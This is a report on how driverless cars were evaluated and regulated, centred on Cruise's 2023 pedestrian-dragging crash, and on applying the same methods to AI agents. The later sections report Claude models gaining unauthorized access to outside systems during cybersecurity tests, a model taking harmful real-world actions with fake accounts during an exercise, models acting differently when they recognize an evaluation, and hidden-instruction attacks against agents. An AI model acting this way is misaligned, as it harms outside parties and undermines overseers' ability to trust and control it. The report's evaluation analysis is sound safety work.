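San Francisco objected that this was unreasonable given how Cruise's cars had performed. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the city had learned through 911 calls of 92 unplanned stops between May 29 and December 31, 2022, or about three a week, and most involved Cruise. The city also described a Cruise car that obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, another that ran over a fire hose, and several that blocked buses or light rail.

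The city's evidence was weak too, because it lacked mileage to go with the 92 stops. Outsiders could not tell whether Cruise's cars were stopping more often per mile or just driving more. But the companies had claimed confidentiality for much of their operating data, and they did not have to report unplanned stops. San Francisco asked the CPUC to collect such figures and publish them for 30 days before any expansion. Until then, the city wanted the CPUC to keep paid driverless cars out of downtown and rush hour, and to let the fleet grow only in set steps.

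Los Angeles's transportation department and an association of transit agencies raised similar concerns, while 39 organizations and individuals wrote in support of Cruise. The supporters included groups representing blind people, who stood to benefit greatly from driverless cars.

CPUC staff treated San Francisco's protest as an ordinary comment because, under the commission's rules, a protest cannot reopen an earlier decision or rely purely on objections to policy. They did not decide whether the city was right about the cars. They then checked whether Cruise's application was complete and whether its passenger safety plan, which has little to do with how the car drives, was reasonable.

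Cruise had argued that the DMV was responsible for driving performance and the city for traffic violations. This was a fair reading of the law, and it meant that San Francisco had brought its evidence about driving to a proceeding that was not designed to judge it. SFMTA made much the same complaint about Waymo's application, which the CPUC proposed to approve without conditions because the plan was complete and seemed reasonable.

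The California Public Utilities Commission approved both Waymo and Cruise on August 10, 2023, by three votes to one. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), the companies could already carry passengers across San Francisco at any hour for free. The vote's main formal effect was to let them charge fares, which gave both companies a reason to put more cars on the road.

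Commissioner John Reynolds, who supported the technology, said in a statement the CPUC released that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers. By this account, the commission allowed the expansion without knowing whether the cars were safer than people. It kept the power to change or revoke its approval.

After Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews later that month, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

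### The October crash and the end of Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard, but still hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then moved off with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which the planned response was to pull over.

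The recall report describes the dragging as "pulling the individual forward". The Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023) puts the distance at about 20 feet and reports that the car ended up with a tire on the pedestrian, who was critically injured.

Cruise met the DMV and NHTSA the next day. The DMV later said the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had meant to play the full recording and rely on it to show what happened, but had internet problems and did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm found poor judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but no plan to deceive them.

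On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds. Three concern danger to the public, and the fourth is that Cruise had "misrepresented" information about the safety of its technology. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* also reported that the DMV acted because of safety concerns and because Cruise had not disclosed the full details. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The order set no end date and did not specify how many miles Cruise would have to drive to regain the permits.

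Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise was testing with safety drivers again by May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). In September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion, and Cruise's driverless service never returned to San Francisco.

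### What the mileage could have warned of

Cruise estimated that, without the software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate is rough because Cruise based it on a search of its driving data and on simulations, and the company had an interest in a low figure. But it shows why a clean record gave little warning. The fault would have had a 1% to 10% chance of causing such a crash in the million miles that Cruise had advertised in April, and a 5% to 39% chance in five million miles. Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to be 95% sure of seeing at least one such crash.

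A fleet with this fault could still have hurt fewer people than average drivers do, if it rarely crashed for any other reason. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers are in about 21 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, and by Cruise's estimate the fault would add between one and ten. The recall was still right, because Cruise knew the cause and could remove it with an update.

A crash table would show little of what went wrong. It would count the Cruise car once, as a vehicle in a serious-injury crash that a human driver had started, and the entry would be the same if the car had stayed still after the impact. A regulator needed the video or an honest narrative to learn that the car had moved.

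San Francisco's reports of stalled cars gave better grounds for caution than Cruise's mileage did, because they showed that the software often handled unexpected situations badly. But they did not point to the October 2 crash, in which the car moved when it should have stayed where it was. The city had complained about cars that failed to move out of the lane. A company that responded by making its cars quicker to pull over could have made errors like the one on October 2 more likely.

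Testing what the car does after a collision would have been the most likely way to find the fault in advance. An engineer can simulate a person lying in front of a stopped car without having to drive 10 million miles for it to happen. But somebody has to think of the case first, which is a reason to have people outside the company review its list of scenarios.

Cruise's incomplete disclosure in October 2023 also made the rest of its record less credible, because the company had counted its own collisions, judged who was to blame and chosen the benchmark. The incomplete disclosure didn't make those figures false, but a regulator who had just learned about the dragging from someone else had much less reason to trust them.

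### Limits short of a suspension

In August 2023 the California DMV had to ask Cruise to cut its fleet, because the agency's main formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. A regulator with only such drastic options may wait too long to use them. Under the new rules, the DMV can impose what it calls "targeted operational restrictions", which include ordering a company to cut its fleet, limiting the area, roads, speeds, hours or weather in which the cars operate, and requiring a person in the vehicle.

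Halving a fleet halves the expected number of crashes, but each remaining car is as dangerous as before. Banning the cars from flooded roads or rush hour keeps them out of conditions in which they fail and lets the rest of the service continue. A fleet limit therefore makes most sense when nobody yet knows what went wrong. Once the cause is clear, a narrower limit will usually do more good with less disruption.

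The California DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which it defined as a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury before an investigation can finish. It barred Waymo from freeways on this ground in November 2026. Waymo's earlier recall for the same problem listed no collisions, so the DMV would not yet have acted if it had waited for the crash rate to rise. The order did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets, where its record is strong.

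To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV decides whether it is satisfied. The rules do not define how much data is enough. For Waymo's freeway problem, construction zones would be a better measure than miles, because most freeway miles contain no construction. If the cars had wrongly entered one zone in 100, Waymo would need about 300 correct passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the new rate was lower, and about 3,000 to show a tenfold improvement. Waymo could collect these passes with safety drivers, counting each time a driver had to step in as a failure. The passes would need to cover many different zones, because cars with the same software will tend to handle the same cones in the same way.

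The new rules also address failures that crash rates don't measure. Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that they will answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and that they will direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic order. Both requirements come from a 2024 state law. A 30-second limit would have helped the San Francisco dispatchers who waited on hold during the blackout. It is also far easier to enforce than a limit on "unreasonable risk", because a city can time the calls.

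The DMV can now also act against a company that submits misleading information or does not answer a request for information on time. After the Cruise case, this power may prove as important as the mileage thresholds.

### What other governments ask for

Federal law has no equivalent of California's permits. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA acts if it finds a defect. A company needs NHTSA's advance approval mainly when its car does not meet a standard, for example because it has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 such vehicles a year for each manufacturer, and the company usually has to argue that they are as safe as ordinary ones.

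The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that House members drafted in early 2026, would raise that limit to 90,000 and require companies to prepare a safety case. If 2,500 cars each drove 100 miles a day, a fault like Cruise's would cause a serious crash once every 40 to 400 days. With 90,000 cars, it would cause one every one to 11 days. A larger fleet reveals a rare fault sooner, but more people may get hurt before the company can fix it, so raising the limit makes it more important to require a safety case beforehand.

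Texas, where both Waymo and Tesla run driverless cars, requires much less of companies than California does. The Texas DMV's rules, adopted under a 2025 law (Senate Bill 2807), require companies to get state authorization and allow the state to sanction them. To qualify, a company mainly has to state that its cars are insured and can obey traffic laws, record data and stop safely if the system fails, and that it has a plan for emergency crews. The state sets no minimum mileage and requires no safety case. Companies can therefore start a service quickly, and nearly all of the state's scrutiny comes after something has gone wrong.

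New York State law still requires a person behind the wheel, and New York City DOT's *Autonomous (Self-Driving) Vehicles* (2021) added the city's own rules for testing. In 2024 the city said it would ask applicants about their tests elsewhere, including any crashes and how often the safety driver had to take over. It thus chose to ask for disengagements, despite their weaknesses as evidence, two years before California stopped doing so.

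New York allowed Waymo to begin testing in 2025 with up to eight cars. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 292,000 miles in a year, and average drivers would have about one police-reported crash over that distance. That is too few miles to produce a local crash rate that can be usefully compared with others, though the trial can show whether the cars cope with double-parked trucks and crowds of pedestrians.

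Great Britain has the most demanding written standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that would make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", whereas Waymo's published comparisons use the average driver. The British standard is hard to apply because nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash, a problem shared by any benchmark based on attentive drivers.

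A crash record can still help show whether a vehicle meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is 82% below the average driver's, so Waymo would fall short on that measure only if careful drivers had fewer than about a fifth as many of these crashes as average drivers. That seems unlikely, though it can't be ruled out, and the record is much weaker evidence about deaths. The standard also covers conduct that crash rates don't measure, such as waiting for a stopped school bus whether or not a child is about to step out.

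The British law also addresses the problem that ended Cruise's service. A company that withholds safety information from the government, or gives it false safety information, can be guilty of a crime, and so can the senior manager responsible for that information. The penalties are heavier if what the company concealed leads to a death or serious injury.

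## What the method would require for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out a task in steps, for example by editing files, running commands or changing a customer's account. Like a test car, it often starts under supervision. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users to approve each command by default, though users could turn these requests off. Blockchain News, summarizing Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reports that new users gave full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The study notes that part of the increase may only be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Still, users are granting the agent wider permission after gaining experience with it, mostly relying on intuition.

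### The evaluation contract

A company that wanted to justify such a permission properly would probably start with the data it already had. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars to show why that can go wrong. Data that companies collect for a regulator, or to monitor their own systems, can be accurate and still be no good for comparing systems. The paper describes four mismatches between the data and the claims it is used to support. The examples for agents extend the same reasoning.

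| Mismatch | Example from driving | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event counted is not the ability claimed | Treating few disengagements as safe driving | Treating approved commands as safe commands |
| Exposure: the count has no suitable denominator | Crash reports without mileage | Incident reports without the number of tasks |
| Domain: the claim covers conditions the data do not | Using city streets to judge freeways | Using practice projects to judge work on a live database |
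| Capture: the count depends on who records what | Companies deciding which takeovers safety required | One company searching its logs while another waits for complaints |

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret the data. Evaluators start with the decision someone has to make and work back to the evidence. The contract specifies the ability being evaluated, the unit of exposure, the conditions the claim covers and how to record and classify events. It also specifies who can see the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluator is.

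Independent evaluation is difficult when the operator holds the data, but Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude operators. They ask for open methods and outside replication where feasible. They also want developers to decide what to record before release, because nobody can recover exposure data that a system never logged.

The contract is a good list of questions but not yet a method, because it sets no thresholds and Lin and colleagues have not tried it on a real system. They mention autonomous agents only in passing and say more study is needed on how well the contract transfers to other fields. Filling one in for an agent would require the things that made the driving comparison possible: a common unit of exposure, visible harm, mandatory reports, a measured human rate and a bounded task.

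### Exposure and harm

The unit for agents could be a session, a user prompt or a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command. Anthropic has analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that developers agreed to share, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. But tool calls differ in how much harm they can do, from listing the files in a folder to deleting a database. Sessions also change over time. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months, so a recent session contains, on average, more of the agent's own work than an older one.

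The choice of denominator can greatly change an incident rate. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or logs of the models' work, so the rate was 21 incidents per million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident and a wider search of 481 million transcripts, which lowered the rate to 0.008 per million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included a lot of work in which the models had little opportunity to gain such access. A better denominator would be the number of opportunities for a particular harm, such as commands that could delete data, just as illegal passes of school buses are better counted per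 stopped bus than per mile.

The fourth incident happened in January but was found only in August because the first search missed it. Ordinary coding errors may stay hidden even longer, since an airbag crash rarely goes unnoticed for seven months. In a survey of 21 experienced users described in *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed people through 71 cases in which an agent's code had a defect that caused no obvious error. In 23 of the cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example, and some people who did bring up the evidence of a defect still failed to deal with it.

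### Reports, a human rate and a bounded task

AI agents are not yet covered by anything equivalent to NHTSA's crash-reporting order. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, finds no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), some regulation, including the European Union's, has begun to require reports of AI incidents, but the existing databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive details such as the reasoning a model wrote out before it acted. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records of public disclosures, including 380 in which the agent itself acted. These records are useful for learning how agents fail, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because a whole campaign of attacks counts as one record, however many people it affected, and there is no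 count of the tasks that went well. Many users couldn't supply better records, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found in a survey of developers that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

A human rate exists for one narrow outcome, new security warnings in code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner on code before and after each change and counted the warnings that the change added. Code written almost entirely by agents had about 3.8 times as many per line as code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as code they wrote together with an agent. Importantly, the comparison used the same scanner and the same unit throughout. But it counted warnings rather than actual break-ins, the developers were early adopters who chose to take part, and people may give agents different work from what they do themselves. It is closer to a comparison of minor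 scrapes that doesn't adjust for the roads driven than to Waymo's airbag figures.

A bounded task may be the hardest condition to meet. A robotaxi has an operational design domain, while more than 45% of the tool calls in SWE-chat were shell commands, which can do nearly anything the user's computer allows. Permission rules can restrict which commands an agent runs, but users often write them broadly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without the user's approval each time, and that many of those rules allowed practically any command.

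### Interruptions and disengagements

The closest thing to a disengagement is a user stopping the agent. In SWE-chat, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Most of these objections have little to do with danger. A safety driver takes over because a crash may be imminent, but a user can often fix the agent's work afterward and may object only over a preference, such as wanting a different button.

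The opposite error, a dangerous action that nobody stops, seems to be more common than on the road. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. As with inattentive safety drivers, missed mistakes would improve the record. If the number of dangerous commands stayed the same, the record would contain about 70% fewer necessary interventions, and the agent would look more than three times safer because its users were tired. The testers were not working on their own projects, so other users may be more careful, but an approval is still weak evidence that a command was safe.

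Approval rates have the same weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. By August, the rate was 97%. The agent may have improved, or people may have stopped reading the requests. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention when decisions are fewer and larger. Even then, people may simply go along with the agent. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the agent was randomly assigned an option to favor, and 50 professional analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

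New users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also approve more actions automatically. Experienced users probably interrupt more because they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, rather than approving every step. The Decoder adds that they may also set more ambitious tasks. If interruptions were read like disengagements, these rates would instead suggest that the agent performs almost twice as badly for experienced users.

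Agents can also stop by themselves, as test cars did when an alarm went off. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the February study, reports that Claude asks for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it, while Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask. Both findings could be right because the two groups of users differ, but neither shows how often an agent should have asked.

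### Agents that recognize a test

A car's software brakes for a pedestrian at the same point whether or not a regulator will read the log. Some AI models, however, show signs of recognizing when someone is evaluating them, and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes.

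A recent case shows how hard it is to interpret good behavior. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

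Mistaking real work for a test could be dangerous too. In Anthropic's own four incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

A clean record under observation can't rule out that an agent behaves differently when no one is checking, just as an old driving record can't rule out a harmful software update. If an assessor is 95% sure that the agent behaves the same way in both cases, even a longer clean record can't guarantee more than 95% confidence in the agent's unobserved behavior.

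Ordinary use helps somewhat here, because an agent is less likely to mistake real work for a test, provided that someone checks the logs without notice. Evaluators already treat this kind of operating record as evidence. In its review of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. But a few weeks of use is weak evidence about failures that are rare or that nobody would notice.

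### Low risk because of limited ability

A system can also have a clean record only because it is not yet capable of much harm. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed on METR's behalf, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed.

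A car that cannot go faster than 15 miles per hour may never kill anyone. That record supports allowing the car at 15, but it gives almost no reason to allow a faster version at 65. In its report, Anthropic also argues from experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. That experience is weaker evidence if the earlier models caused no trouble partly because they lacked the ability to.

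An argument that relies on limited ability can also stop holding quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

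### Where a record could work

In some respects agents are easier to assess than cars. A developer can log every action, give two versions the same task a thousand times and undo many mistakes by restoring a file. Outside access is also growing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how well people can oversee agents, checked by embedded outside evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders have much to check yet, because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that could be verified or refuted.

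Anthropic has already widened one permission on evidence of this kind. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users, so an automated checker reviews each action instead of the user. Anthropic claimed that the checker is at least as safe as an average person clicking through requests. In the experiment with paid testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is similar to limiting where a car may drive.

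The evidence from real use is weaker because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. If the systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the rate across all sessions would have been slightly higher in auto mode (0.072% against 0.063%). Anthropic could settle which mode had the higher rate by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each.

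Agents that handle accounts may be better candidates than coding agents, because a company can define their work more narrowly. Suppose a shop lets an agent approve refunds of up to $100. Auditors check random samples of decisions by the agent and by the shop's human clerks, without knowing who made each one. If the clerks get 1% wrong, finding no errors in 300 of the agent's refunds would show with 95% confidence that the agent is no worse. Raising the limit to $1,000 would require a new sample that covers the larger refunds.

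The sample would miss a flaw that only a fraudster would look for, such as a hidden instruction in an email that makes the agent approve any claim. People rarely try to make a Waymo crash, but someone who finds a way to fool a refund agent will use it as often as they can. Anthropic commissioned a test of hidden-instruction attacks, with 72 scenarios run ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If repeated runs of a scenario usually end the same way, the test amounts to 72 trials, and the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 4%.
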